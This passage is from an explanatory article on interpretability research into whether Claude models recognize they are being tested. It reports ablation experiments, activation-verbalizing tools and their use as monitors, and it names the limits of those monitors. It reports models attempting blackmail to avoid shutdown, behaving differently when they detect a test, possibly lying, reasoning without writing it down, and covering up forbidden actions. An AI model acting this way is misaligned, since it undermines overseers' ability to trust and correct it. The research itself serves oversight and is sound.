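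The researchers could also have asked Opus afterward whether the transcript came from an evaluation. But the question might lead it to put together clues it had not considered before, as may have happened with the wall in the maze. Opus might also lie. A verbalizer that sees a single activation has less material for new inferences, and its training does not reward hiding what the activation contains.

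### Does the awareness affect behavior?

All of this is evidence that the belief is present, but a model could recognize a test and still behave just as it would in real use. To find out, a tester has to remove the recognition and check whether the model's behavior changes.

Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a version of the blackmail scenario. They ablated the Jacobian lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" across the middle layers and ran six prompts 30 times each.

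| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Model states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the ablation had no effect, each of the 13 attempts would be about equally likely to fall in either column, and the chance of all 13 falling in the second would be less than one in 8,000. The runs share six prompts, so they aren't fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Without the ablation, Sonnet typically began its reasoning by calling the scenario a test of its ethics, whereas with the ablation it treated the shutdown as real. In most of the ablated runs it still refused, saying that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. Recognizing the test was therefore only one of the reasons for its good behavior.

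Nanda worried that the ablation in this experiment may act only through the words the model writes. Ablating an equal number of unrelated words would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model.

Another gap is that the experiment mainly covers awareness that the model expresses, since Sonnet usually wrote that it was in a test, while the NLA results concern awareness that Opus 4.6 does not express. To connect the two, a tester would have to find runs in which a model represents the test but never mentions it, remove that representation, and see whether the model behaves differently. The odd-number experiment comes closest, since Opus never mentioned the reward and editing the belief changed its choice. But that belief was about a reward rather than a test, and the behavior was hard to reproduce.

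### From research tool to monitor

Anthropic looks for recurring themes in NLA explanations and tries to confirm what they suggest with other methods before fully trusting them. In the rigged-tool case, it formed a hypothesis from the explanations and tested it with attribution graphs. An NLA can't show which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and it may miss information that a model can't put into words.

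The compute it requires also limits its use. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation it processes, so translating every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Checking everything a model generates during training would take far more compute.

Demand for such tools is growing all the same. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand neural networks completely to safety work that could pay off within 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without a chain of thought. Another is that models have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators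 want to know what the models were thinking at the time. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text on models in use, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
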